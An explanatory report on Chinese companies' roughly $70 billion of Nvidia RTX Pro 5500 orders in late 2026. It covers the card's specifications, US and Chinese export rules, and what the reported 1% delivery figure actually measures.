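# China's $70 billion of Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 orders and the report that only 1% would arrive (November 2026)

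## The card, its buyers and how the orders came about

On November 4, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Chinese technology companies had ordered roughly $70 billion worth of RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, about 6 million of them, from the American chip designer Nvidia. According to Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026), a summary of the Bloomberg story, the buyers expected about 1% of those cards to arrive over the next four months. Other outlets then covered the story under headlines such as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order*.

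Nvidia designs most of the processors that companies use to build and run AI models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Since 2022 the US government has restricted sales of the most powerful ones to China. The RTX Pro 5500 is a weaker product that, according to press reports, stays within the limits. Nvidia markets it for professional computers, but the companies that ordered so many run chatbots, shopping sites and video apps.

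### GPUs, training and inference

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does thousands of simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, because a computer can calculate each pixel's color independently. Neural networks, the programs behind today's AI models, also run well on GPUs. Nearly all their work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and a GPU can split each multiplication into small pieces and do them at the same time.

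An AI language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual one, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of words. The chips have to hold the parameters, the pending adjustments and running averages of earlier adjustments. In a common setup, these take up about 16 bytes per parameter, or about 1,120 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters, which would fill at least 14 cards of 84 GB each. The chips also have to exchange their adjustments at every step, so even fast chips sit idle if the links between them are slow.

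Inference is running a model after its training is over. The parameters stay fixed, and the model uses them to answer a request, producing the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each parameter takes one byte, a common level of compression, the same 70-billion-parameter model fills 70 GB and fits on a single 84 GB card, with some room left for the text of the conversation. According to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Tech Firms ByteDance, Alibaba & Tencent Order Over ₹3.3 Lakh Crore*, inference generally takes less computing power than training. One answer takes very little computing power compared with a training run, but a company that answers hundreds of millions of requests a day still needs a great many chips.

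A chip's memory size and memory bandwidth matter especially for inference. Memory size determines whether a model fits on the chip. Bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can read from memory each second, limits how fast a reply appears, because the chip has to read the parameters again for each new token. Big models need a lot of both. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it would need at least 12 cards with 84 GB of memory each, and the links between cards would start to matter for inference too.

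### Workstation cards and data-center chips

A workstation is a powerful computer for professional work such as engineering design, film effects or scientific simulation. Its graphics card plugs into a standard slot, has sockets for monitors and usually has its own fans. A data-center AI chip has no monitor sockets. Server makers typically put eight in one machine and wire many machines into a cluster.

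Graphics cards also use a different kind of memory, GDDR7, in which separate memory chips sit around the processor on the circuit board. Data-center chips use HBM, stacks of memory right beside the processor with thousands of connections to it. HBM moves far more data each second and costs more. The other large difference is in the links between chips. The standard slot, PCIe 5.0, carries about 64 GB per second in each direction, while Nvidia's own connection on its H200 data-center chip carries 450 GB per second each way. The slower link is a serious handicap for training, where chips constantly exchange results, but it hardly matters for inference with a model that fits on one card.

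The two kinds of product are less distinct commercially than in their engineering. Nvidia sells a sister card, the RTX Pro 6000, in a server edition, a workstation edition for computers with one GPU, and another workstation edition for computers with up to four. All three have 96 GB of GDDR7. The RTX Pro 5500 is labelled "Workstation Edition", but Nvidia describes it as a product for rack-mounted workstations, according to the Chinese portal 中华网's *84GB GDDR7！英伟达RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell专业显卡登场* (2026). These machines sit in a server rack while their users work elsewhere. A buyer could use them, with little change, to fill a hall with inference hardware.

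### The RTX Pro 5500

Nvidia launched the card with little publicity. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7*, found an official product page on September 14 but no press release. The name places the card in the middle of Nvidia's workstation range, and TweakTown's *NVIDIA debuts RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell workstation GPU with 84GB of GDDR7* (2026) puts it between the RTX Pro 5000 and the RTX Pro 6000.

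ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила ускоритель RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Workstation Edition* (2026), a Russian report on the launch, gives the fullest list of specifications. The card uses the GB202 chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, with 21,760 CUDA cores, which are small arithmetic units that work in parallel. It has 84 GB of GDDR7 memory with a bandwidth of up to 1,398 GB per second. It draws up to 600 watts, connects to the rest of the computer through a PCIe 5.0 slot, and is available with air or liquid cooling.

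The RTX Pro 5500 has the same core count as the GeForce RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card. Lilly points out that the newer card has more than 2.6 times as much memory. Equal core counts do not guarantee equal speed on AI work, because separate units called Tensor Cores do most of the multiplication in neural networks, and Nvidia can set their speed differently from one product to the next.

The width of the connection between the card's processor and its memory is in some doubt. PNY, which makes cards for Nvidia, lists it as 416 bits, as does ServerNews. Lilly suspected a typing error for 448 bits, because 84 GB on a 416-bit connection would mean mixing memory chips of two sizes. He is probably right, since each GDDR7 chip normally uses a 32-bit channel, so 448 bits makes 14 channels, and two 3 GB chips on each channel come to exactly 84 GB. The discrepancy matters little to buyers because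 Nvidia itself lists the bandwidth.

An operator can also split the card into two isolated halves, each with up to 42 GB of memory and its own share of the cores. Each half could run a smaller model for a separate set of users without slowing the other down. The memory has error correction, which catches stray faults in stored data and is useful in machines that run day and night.

The table compares the RTX Pro 5500 with the gaming card that uses the same chip and with two of Nvidia's data-center chips, the H200 and the B300. The H200 is from the older Hopper generation and the B300 is from the Blackwell generation. The figures for those three products are Nvidia's published specifications.

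| Product | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX Pro 5500 | 84 GB GDDR7 | 1,398 GB/s | Yes, by press accounts |
| GeForce RTX 5090 | 32 GB GDDR7 | 1,792 GB/s | No |
| H200 | 141 GB HBM | 4,800 GB/s | Case by case, with a license |
| B300 | 288 GB HBM | 8,000 GB/s | No |

The RTX Pro 5500 has much more memory than the RTX 5090 gaming card but reads it more slowly. Nvidia launched a slower variant of the gaming card, the RTX 5090 D, for the Chinese market in 2025. The RTX Pro 5500 trails the data-center chips more in bandwidth than in capacity. An H200 has 1.7 times its memory and 3.4 times its bandwidth. Four RTX Pro 5500 cards would hold 336 GB, more than the 288 GB of one B300, but their combined bandwidth would be about 5,600 GB per second, and data passing among them would have to go through the slower PCIe slots.

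### Who ordered it

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent account for about half the orders. ByteDance owns TikTok, its Chinese counterpart Douyin and the chatbot Doubao. Alibaba runs online marketplaces and one of China's largest cloud-computing businesses, develops the Qwen family of AI models and has a chip division, T-Head. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat, publishes games and runs a cloud-computing business.

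Their orders became public on October 20 in a Reuters story, which BNN Bloomberg carried as *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Reuters's sources said the three companies had ordered more than 3 million cards, at about $11,400 each, and that all customers in China had ordered more than 6 million in total. At 600 watts each, 6 million cards running at full power would draw 3.6 gigawatts, not counting the computers around them.

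The other half of the orders is harder to trace. One buyer, the Shenzhen-listed company Tansun Technology, disclosed on October 13 that it would buy 20,000 of the cards, according to *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (권, 2026). Tansun warned in the same disclosure that the cards might arrive late or in smaller numbers.

The three large companies plan to use the cards mainly for inference, according to Reuters's sources, cited in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026). That fits their businesses, because each offers AI services to a very large public, and every question to a chatbot uses computing time even after training has finished. It also fits the hardware, because the card has plenty of memory and its slow links to other cards limit inference less than training.

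### Why demand appeared in 2026

A year earlier, a similar product had attracted few buyers. In mid-2025 Nvidia launched the RTX Pro 6000D, which many reports call the RTX 6000D, a card it had cut down to meet the US rules. 권 says Chinese companies thought it too expensive for what it could do. Stan, citing the Reuters sources, says they were hoping Washington would soon let them buy something stronger. The two explanations are compatible, since a buyer who expects a better card soon is less willing to pay a high price for a modest one.

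The restrictions stayed, and the better chips did not come in the way the buyers had hoped. Computing capacity in China remained scarce. Nvidia stopped making the RTX Pro 6000D, and the card's price in China reportedly doubled.

Chinese buyers' attitudes had changed by the time the RTX Pro 5500 appeared in September 2026. Free Press Journal notes that, going by the specifications, the new card performs about as well as the one Chinese companies had passed over. If so, technical improvement explains little of the rush, and a better explanation is that buyers had stopped waiting. Orders on this scale may also reflect a fear of missing out on a small supply, which would make them a poor measure of how many cards the companies could use.

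Beijing also had a say, because China has its own limits on imports of American chips. On September 27 the technology news site The Information reported that China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others about their plans to buy the card and told some companies it intended to approve the purchases. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to AsiaOne's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). The later orders make the report more believable, though companies can place orders before they have permission to import.

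### Timeline

- **September 14, 2026:** News sites report the RTX Pro 5500 from Nvidia's new product page.
- **September 27:** The Information reports that the Chinese government intends to approve purchases.
- **October 13:** Tansun Technology discloses its purchase of 20,000 cards.
- **October 20:** Reuters reports the orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.
- **November 4:** Bloomberg reports total orders of about $70 billion and the buyers' expectation of roughly 1% in four months.
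- **December:** Customers expect the first samples.
- **First quarter of 2027:** Customers expect commercial deliveries to begin.

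## Whether the card may be sold to China

Nvidia can deliver the cards only if the US government allows it to export them and the Chinese government allows Chinese companies to import them.

Press reports call the RTX Pro 5500 "export-compliant". The term refers only to US law and means that Nvidia can ship the card to China without a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. BIS need not have certified the card, because exporters normally work out for themselves which rules apply to a product, though they can ask BIS for a formal classification. Separate rules still bar sales of compliant cards to military users and to companies on a US blacklist.

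### The US limits on speed

The main limits are in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, the US catalogue of goods that may need an export license. The Bureau of Industry and Security created the entry in October 2022 and rewrote it a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The original version covered fast chips only if they also had fast links to other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower links. The rewritten entry sets limits on total processing performance and performance density, regardless of link speed.

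Total processing performance, or TPP, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. This puts speeds at different bit lengths on one scale. A chip that does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

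Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. BIS added this measure because buyers could otherwise get around a TPP limit by combining many smaller chips, each just below the limit.

Export controls cover any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. A chip designed or marketed for data centers also needs a license if it has a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2, or a TPP of 2,400 or more and a density of at least 1.6. Under the 2023 rule, officials were to review license applications for China with a presumption of denial, although the H200 now gets a case-by-case review.

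Gaming and workstation products are exempt from the lower limits if their TPP is under 4,800. Above that, their makers may be able to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) instead of applying for a license. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) keeps this notification compulsory for China. BIS guidance requires the exporter to state the product's TPP and density and to supply documents showing whether it is for data centers or consumers. Each notification can name only one end user, and no distributor may be a party. These conditions make notification impractical for a card sold in shops, though it might suit one very large order from ByteDance. BIS can also respond to a notification by requiring a license.

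### Working out the TPP

Nvidia advertises the GeForce RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers. The figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips half the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. The regulation counts speed without the shortcut, so the calculation starts from half the advertised figure:

3,352 ÷ 2 × 4 = 6,704

The gaming card is therefore well over the limit. For the RTX 5090 D, the version Nvidia made for China in 2025, the advertised speed is 2,375 trillion operations:

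2,375 ÷ 2 × 4 = 4,750

Nvidia kept the RTX 5090D about 1% below the limit. 3DTested's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance* explains that Nvidia slowed only the card's AI arithmetic and kept the core count and most other specifications. The previous top gaming card, the RTX 4090, exceeded the limit by about 10%, and Nvidia made a reduced version of that card too.

The exemption for gaming and workstation products roughly doubles the speed Nvidia can offer without a license. The GB202 chip has an area of about 750 square millimeters, which gives the RTX 5090 D a density of about 6.3. A data-center product with that density and a TPP of 4,750 would need a license. To avoid needing one for a chip of this size, Nvidia would have to cut the TPP to below about 2,400.

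The calculation for the RTX Pro 5500 lacks its main input, the card's AI speed, which 中华网's list of the launch specifications omits. TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration* reports that the card has 680 Tensor Cores, the same number as the RTX 5090. If they ran at the same speed, the card's TPP would be about 6,700 and it would not be export-compliant. So either the press description is wrong or Nvidia has slowed the Tensor Cores by at least 28%. The second is much more likely, since Nvidia did that with the RTX 5090 D.

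An official speed figure, quoted the same way as the RTX 5090's, would settle most of the question. Below about 1,200 trillion operations per second, the card would fall within the speed limits even as a data-center product. Between 1,200 and 2,400, it would fall within them only as a workstation product. At 2,400 or more, Nvidia would have to notify BIS or get a license.

### The limit on memory bandwidth

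A card can pass the speed limits and still need a license because of its memory bandwidth. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, a data-center chip Nvidia had built to fit the 2023 limits. The requirement also covered any chip with equivalent memory bandwidth or interconnect performance, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Expected to Launch RTX PRO 6000 Special Edition* (2025).

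The H20 reads 4,000 GB per second from its memory, so a literal reading of "equivalent" would not restrict graphics cards. But that month Intel, which also sells AI chips in China, told its customers there that it would need a license for chips with at least 1,400 GB per second of memory bandwidth, 1,100 of link bandwidth, or 1,700 of the two combined. BIS set these limits in letters to individual companies rather than a published rule, so outsiders know them only secondhand.

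Nvidia's products for China since then closely fit the figure of 1,400 GB per second. The RTX 5090 D had the same bandwidth as the ordinary gaming card, 1,792 GB per second, and Nvidia withdrew it as the restrictions tightened, according to SlashGear's *Why The RTX 5090 Gaming GPU Is Banned In China*. Its replacement, the RTX 5090 D V2, has a quarter less memory and bandwidth, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 limits AI performance even more* attributes to the US rules. An earlier leak, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly plans new RTX 5090 DD variant for China*, put the new bandwidth at 1,344 GB per second.

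The RTX Pro 6000D, the workstation card that sold poorly in 2025, came even closer to the limit. Its memory bandwidth was about 1,398 GB per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Why nobody is buying Nvidia 6000D in China*. Club386's *Nvidia RTX 6000D teardown shows 84GB VRAM using 3GB memory chips* reports that Nvidia reached that figure by removing four memory chips from the RTX Pro 6000 design, which cut the capacity from 96 GB to 84 GB, and narrowing the connection to the processor. The RTX Pro 5500 has the same capacity and bandwidth as the 6000D.

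| Product | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Against the US limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 1,792 GB/s | Over both |
| RTX 5090 D | 4,750 | 1,792 GB/s | Over on bandwidth |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | 4,750 | 1,344 GB/s | Under both |
| RTX Pro 6000D | Not published | About 1,398 GB/s | Under on bandwidth |
| RTX Pro 5500 | Unconfirmed | 1,398 GB/s | Under on bandwidth |

The limits in the table are a TPP of 4,800, which applies to products that are not for data centers, and a bandwidth of 1,400 GB per second.

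The memory's speed also suggests that Nvidia aimed for the limit, which applies at 1,400 GB per second "or more". The card's memory moves 1,398. TechRadar counts 28 memory chips of 3 GB each, on both sides of the board, which supports Lilly's guess that the connection is 448 bits wide. At the RTX 5090's rate of 28 billion signals per second for each bit, a 448-bit connection would move 1,568 GB per second. At 25 billion it would move exactly 1,400, which would still reach the limit. The card's actual speed corresponds to a rate very slightly below 25 billion. Nvidia may also have wanted to keep the card slower than the RTX Pro 6000, but that would not explain a number so close to the threshold.

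The card is easily within the other two limits. Its PCIe connection carries about 128 GB per second, counting both directions, which brings the total bandwidth to about 1,526 GB per second.

None of these limits restricts the amount of memory, which helps explain the card's unusual combination of large memory and modest bandwidth. If a model fills 70 GB, the card can read all its parameters about 20 times a second, so a single conversation would get at most about 20 tokens a second with the ordinary method of generating one token per reading. But an operator can serve many conversations with each reading, and a large memory leaves room for more of them.

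### A workstation card in a server

The exemption from the lower speed limits depends on whether Nvidia designed or marketed the card for data centers. The buyer's intended use does not affect the exemption, even though the large Chinese orders are almost certainly for data centers.

There is decent evidence that the RTX Pro 5500 is a workstation product. It has up to four monitor sockets, hardware for ray tracing (a way of drawing realistic light) and professional graphics drivers. SHI, an American reseller, lists it at $17,999. But according to 中华网, Nvidia includes AI agents among the card's uses, alongside simulation and graphics. A rack-mounted workstation with several of these cards is also physically very similar to an AI server.

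A server with eight of these cards would have 672 GB of memory. If each card's TPP were just below the limit, the server's combined TPP would be about 38,000, more than twice that of a single H200. But the regulation applies the TPP limit to each chip separately and controls a server only if it contains a controlled chip, so a server with eight compliant cards is also compliant. BIS introduced the performance density test to stop buyers from combining smaller chips this way, but workstation products are exempt from that test.

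BIS could close this gap without writing a new rule. If it decided the card was a data-center product, the TPP limit would fall to about 2,400, and a card above that would need a license. It could also tell Nvidia by letter that the RTX Pro 5500 needs a license, as it did with the H20.

A separate US control depends on what the buyer builds. Exporters need a license for chips that they know will go into a Chinese supercomputer, even if the chips are below the 3A090 limits. The definition of a supercomputer includes any system that can do 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet. About 1,900 cards, a tiny share of the Chinese orders, would reach that total if they matched the RTX 5090's speed on 32-bit operations. They would fill some 240 servers with eight cards each.

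The supercomputer rule probably does not rule out the orders. Its definition describes closely coupled processors working in parallel, and a hall of servers that each answer separate requests may not count as one system. BIS also did not publicly invoke the rule when Chinese internet companies bought very large numbers of H20 chips in 2024. The rule would matter more if a buyer linked thousands of the cards to train a model.

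### What US officials have said

Reuters called the card export-compliant in its October 20 story on the orders but did not attribute that description to BIS. In the version BNN Bloomberg carried, Reuters ranked the card among the most powerful Nvidia chips still available to Chinese buyers. According to a press report in late September, Washington had not said whether Nvidia could ship the card to China.

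Both accounts can be right, because BIS has no reason to announce anything about a product that needs no license. The agency had made no known public statement on the card by early December. The Commerce Department issued a chip rule in November, but CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reported that it concerns remote access to chips in data centers outside China.

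What Nvidia told customers is better evidence than the silence. According to Reuters's sources, the company said it could not guarantee their orders because demand far exceeded planned production. A supplier waiting for a US license would have had good reason to mention that too. Together with the bandwidth figure, this makes it likely that Nvidia believes it can ship the card without a license. It is less certain that BIS agrees, particularly about what counts as a workstation product.

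US policy could also change before commercial deliveries begin. The Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

### Permission from Beijing

China has not published technical thresholds like those in the US rules. Officials generally tell companies privately what they may buy, and customs can hold a shipment at the border. The card's specifications do not determine whether China will allow it. In 2025 Chinese regulators told companies to cancel purchases of the RTX Pro 6000D, which has the same memory capacity and bandwidth as the new card.

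The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology appears more favorable this time. The Information reported in September that the ministry planned to approve purchases and had asked companies how many cards they wanted and what they would use them for. The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026) took these questions as a sign that Beijing might ease its earlier import curbs. The questions suggest that the ministry may approve purchases company by company, perhaps with a limit for each.

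No formal approval had become public by early December. This is only weak evidence that none was given, because Chinese decisions on Nvidia chips usually become known through unnamed sources.

US approval does not guarantee Chinese approval. Washington cleared 10 Chinese companies to buy the H200, but about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large internet companies had nevertheless received about 10,000 each. The arrival of the first RTX Pro 5500 samples would therefore be weak evidence that Beijing will let in millions.

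## What was reported and what the 1% measures

The 1% figure comes from one Bloomberg article, published on November 4, 2026, which cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Spanish news agency Europa Press gave a detailed account of the article two days later. Its *Nvidia solo será capaz de cubrir el 1% de la demanda* (2026) puts the 1% at tens of thousands of cards. Bloomberg's sources also described a schedule of several thousand cards by the end of 2026 and tens of thousands more around February.

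None of the companies confirmed these numbers. Nvidia declined to comment on shipment figures, though a spokesperson complained to Bloomberg about American and Chinese trade restrictions. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance did not respond to Bloomberg's questions, according to Radar Digital.

The Reuters story of October 20 also relied on unnamed sources. Three people described Nvidia's warning that it could not guarantee the orders, but only one gave a percentage, saying Nvidia had told partners they might get 5% to 10% of what they requested. Another said Nvidia had indicated it could make at most 3 million of the cards worldwide in 2027. Two sources gave the order total of more than 6 million, according to the version in BNN Bloomberg. The evidence for a large shortage is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular number of deliveries.

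The best on-record evidence is Tansun Technology's warning to its shareholders, published a week before the Reuters story, that its 20,000 cards might arrive late or in smaller numbers. The company cited short supply and foreign restrictions on technology, as 권 reports. It did not say how many cards it expected or when.

### How the headlines changed the claim

Tom's Hardware wrote in its headline that Nvidia "can only fulfill 1%" of the Chinese order. Its article was more careful, quoting Bloomberg's phrase "some tens of thousands, or roughly 1%" and adding that these cards will arrive over the next few months. Europa Press included "in the coming months" in its headline. Radar Digital left the time frame out of its headline but gave it in the first paragraph.

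The 1% is the share of orders that buyers expect to have in hand by about early March 2027, according to Bloomberg's sources. The same sources expect hundreds of thousands of cards by the end of 2027. The Tom's Hardware headline omits the March date, so a reader who sees only the headline would reasonably conclude that the other 99% will never come, which contradicts what Bloomberg's sources expect.

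The headline also presented a forecast by customers as a statement about what Nvidia can supply. The buyers expect few cards because Nvidia plans to make few, but a company may be able to make more cards than it chooses to allocate to one country.

The same outlet, Tom's Hardware, had covered the Reuters story two weeks earlier in *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500*. Its headline mentioned warnings that "only 10% of orders are fulfillable", the top of the 5% to 10% range that Reuters's source had given. There is no good evidence that the outlook became ten times worse in those two weeks, as the two headlines together suggest. The 1% covers four months, while the 5% to 10% was given without a period and probably covers a longer one.

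The November article in Tom's Hardware also wrongly suggests that orders had doubled from the $35 billion in earlier reports to $70 billion. The $35 billion covered only the three largest buyers, and the same Reuters story had already given the total for all Chinese customers. Bloomberg's story added a delivery schedule, but the volume of orders was already public.

### What goes into the 1%

A delivery share is the number of cards delivered in a stated period divided by the number ordered:

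60,000 ÷ 6,000,000 = 1%

The figure of 60,000 cards is 1% of the 6 million ordered, not a number Bloomberg's sources gave. It fits "some tens of thousands", but that phrase could cover anything from about 20,000 cards (0.3% of the orders) to about 90,000 (1.5%). The 1% is a rounded description of a vague quantity, so a later count of 40,000 or 80,000 should not be a surprise.

The share depends heavily on the period. The four months run from early November to early March, and Stan reports that customers expect only samples before the first quarter of 2027. If the February batch is the first commercial delivery, as seems likely, about three of the four months fall before normal sales begin, and the 1% mostly measures one month's shipments.

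Timing explains only part of the shortfall. If Nvidia could deliver all 6 million cards evenly over the twelve months from February 2027, it would ship 500,000 a month, and the buyers would have about 8% of their order by early March. They expect about 1%. A slow start to production might account for some of the gap, since factories rarely reach full output in the first month, but the forecasts for the rest of 2027 show the shortage continuing.

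The share also falls when buyers order more cards, even if Nvidia's deliveries stay the same. If the Chinese companies had ordered 3 million cards in total, the same 60,000 would have been 2%. The number of cards is therefore a better guide than the percentage to what China will receive.

Individual customers could receive more or less than 1% of their orders. If Nvidia divided the first 60,000 cards in proportion to orders, the three large companies would together get about 30,000, and Tansun would get 200, enough for 25 servers with eight cards each. Nvidia could instead supply its biggest customers first, or give every customer a minimum quantity for testing. Filling Tansun's whole order would take a third of the cards expected in China by early March.

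### The published forecasts

The Information reported a much higher supply figure in September: 500,000 cards a quarter for China. The table compares it with the later figures from Reuters and Bloomberg. The shares are all percentages of 6 million orders, but Reuters's sources said "more than" 6 million, so the true shares would be slightly lower.

| Published | Outlet | Supply figure | Period | Share of 6 million |
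|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | The Information | 500,000 a quarter for China | Each quarter | 8% a quarter, or 33% a year |
| October 20 | Reuters | 5% to 10% of quantities requested | Not stated | 5% to 10%, or 300,000 to 600,000 cards |
| October 20 | Reuters | At most 3 million worldwide | 2027 | 50%, if every card went to China |
| November 4 | Bloomberg | Several thousand | By the end of 2026 | About 0.1% |
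| November 4 | Bloomberg | Some tens of thousands | To about early March 2027 | About 1% |
| November 4 | Bloomberg | 700,000 | By the end of 2027 | About 12% |

Bloomberg's three figures belong to one schedule, in which the share of the order filled grows from 0.1% to 12% as deliveries accumulate. A headline could have used the last figure, which means Nvidia could fill about an eighth of the order by the end of next year. That is still a severe shortage, but the 12% figure describes the situation better than the 1% because it covers most of a year of commercial deliveries.

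### Whose 700,000 cards?

According to Radar Digital, the forecast of 700,000 is an internal projection by one of the main buyers. Neither Radar Digital nor Europa Press says explicitly whether it covers deliveries to all Chinese customers or only to that buyer. Europa Press gives the number right after the schedule for all buyers, and Radar Digital compares it with the full 6 million, so both treat it as a figure for all of China.

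Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent together ordered a little over 3 million cards, an average of about 1 million each. If one of them expected 700,000 for itself, it would be counting on roughly 70% of an average order, which is very hard to reconcile with Nvidia's warning that partners might get 5% to 10%. If every Chinese customer received the same share, Nvidia would have to send China 4.2 million cards by the end of 2027, well above the 3 million it reportedly said was the most it could make for the whole world.

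The check is not conclusive, because the split of orders among the three companies is not public. A buyer that had ordered 2 million cards would need only 35% of them to reach 700,000, and it might expect better treatment than smaller customers. But 35% is far above the range that Reuters reported, while 700,000 cards for all of China would be 12% of orders, only slightly above that range. The projection therefore very probably covers the whole country.

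A large buyer would make such an estimate to work out how many cards it will get, which depends on how many Nvidia sends to China and what share the buyer can win from its rivals. But one customer's guess is weaker evidence than a production plan from Nvidia would be. Europa Press notes that the total could still change as Nvidia adjusts its capacity.

### Which forecasts agree

Bloomberg's figures for February and the end of 2027 are consistent with each other. If about 60,000 cards arrive by early March, another 640,000 would have to follow over the remaining ten months of the year to reach 700,000. That is 64,000 a month, close to what the buyers expect around February alone. Europa Press says Nvidia is expected to raise production. Reaching 700,000 would take only a small increase if the February batch is near the top of "tens of thousands", but a larger one if it is only 20,000 or 30,000.

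At 64,000 a month, Nvidia would need almost seven more years after 2027 to deliver the remaining 5.3 million cards. It usually releases a new generation of workstation cards every two or three years, so most of these orders would lapse or move to another product long before then. The Tom's Hardware headline is therefore less misleading than it first appears, because much of the order may well never arrive, although the 1% figure is not evidence of that.

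Reuters's figure of 5% to 10% is consistent with Bloomberg's schedule if it covers deliveries up to about the end of 2027. It would then mean 300,000 to 600,000 cards, compared with the buyer's projection of 700,000. The difference of 100,000 between the top of that range and the projection is small for estimates of this kind, and Nvidia could have slightly improved its offer in the two weeks between the stories. The figure would conflict with Bloomberg's schedule if it covered only the period to early March, because even 5% would be five times what the buyers expect by then. Nvidia is unlikely to have meant so short a period, because commercial deliveries start only in the first quarter.

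The worldwide limit of 3 million is consistent with 700,000 for China, since Nvidia also sells the card elsewhere and "at most" allows any lower number. But if Nvidia made 3 million and sent fewer than 700,000 to China, it would have to sell more than 2.3 million in other countries. Customers there can buy the stronger RTX Pro 6000, so they seem unlikely to want that many of the weaker card. It is more likely that Nvidia plans to make far fewer than 3 million, or that the buyer's projection is too cautious.

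Even in the best case for the Chinese companies, in which 3 million cards are made and all go to China, half of their order would still be unfilled at the end of 2027.

Only The Information's figure clearly conflicts with Bloomberg's. At 500,000 cards a quarter, China would receive 2 million during 2027, nearly three times the buyer's projection. Over any four months it would receive about 670,000, or 11 times the expected 60,000. The slow start easily explains the four-month gap, because The Information's rate could apply only once production was fully under way, but it does not easily explain the gap for 2027 as a whole.

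The two could still both be right if output rose very late. China might get 60,000 cards by early March, 140,000 from then until the end of September, and 500,000 in the last quarter, for a total of 700,000. Deliveries would then average about 20,000 a month through spring and summer, below what the buyers expect around February, before rising eightfold. Such a production plan is possible, but nothing in the reports suggests it.

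A simpler explanation is that the plan shrank, or that The Information's source was too optimistic. The figure dates from September, before the size of the orders became public and before Nvidia's reported warnings to customers. In October, two of Reuters's sources said they expected Nvidia to devote much of its manufacturing capacity at TSMC to its next data-center platform from 2027, which would leave less for this card. The September figure fits the worldwide limit, since 2 million cards for China would leave 1 million for everyone else. It might therefore reflect what Nvidia could make, while the later forecasts reflect what it intends to make for China.

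The later figures deserve more weight because they come from people who had seen how Nvidia responded to the orders. They may still be too low, because a supplier that cannot meet demand has reason to promise little, and a customer planning its data centers has reason to count only on cards it is fairly sure of getting. Reuters and Bloomberg may also have spoken to some of the same people, which would make the agreement between their reports weaker evidence. A reasonable estimate is that China will receive 300,000 to 1 million cards by the end of 2027, or roughly 5% to 17% of the orders.

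### Deliveries by early December

No shipment to a Chinese customer appears to have been publicly reported by early December 2026. This is weak evidence about the forecasts, because Nvidia had promised only samples for that month. A few thousand cards spread among many buyers could also arrive without any announcement, since 3,000 cards would fill only 375 eight-card servers.

The February batch will be a better test. If the buyers have received several tens of thousands of cards by early March, Bloomberg's schedule will have held, and monthly deliveries after that will show whether 700,000 is realistic. If they have received only samples, the cause could be Nvidia's production or a decision in Washington or Beijing. Tansun may provide some of the first firm evidence, since it has told its shareholders how many cards it is due to receive.

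## How firm the $70 billion of orders is

An "order" can be anything from a company asking whether a supplier could provide a million cards to a purchase it has already paid for. The table lists five stages of a purchase and the public evidence on the RTX Pro 5500 at each one.

| Stage | What the buyer commits to | Evidence on the RTX Pro 5500 |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Nothing | China's industry ministry asked companies about their buying plans |
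| Requested quantity | Usually nothing until the supplier accepts | Reuters reported likely deliveries as a share of "quantities requested" |
| Binding purchase order | Taking the cards and paying for them if they arrive | Tansun Technology's contract for 20,000 cards |
| Prepaid order | Paying some or all of the price in advance | Tansun's contract requires an advance payment of undisclosed size |
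| Booked revenue | The supplier has delivered, so the full price is normally due | None, since commercial deliveries begin in 2027 |

The 6 million cards are most likely requested quantities, some of them under binding contracts. The Reuters story in BNN Bloomberg describes the value of the three largest companies' orders only as a "potential combined value". Nvidia is unlikely to have accepted binding orders for twice as many cards as it reportedly said it could make in 2027. No public report mentions deposits or cancellation terms for ByteDance, Alibaba or Tencent.

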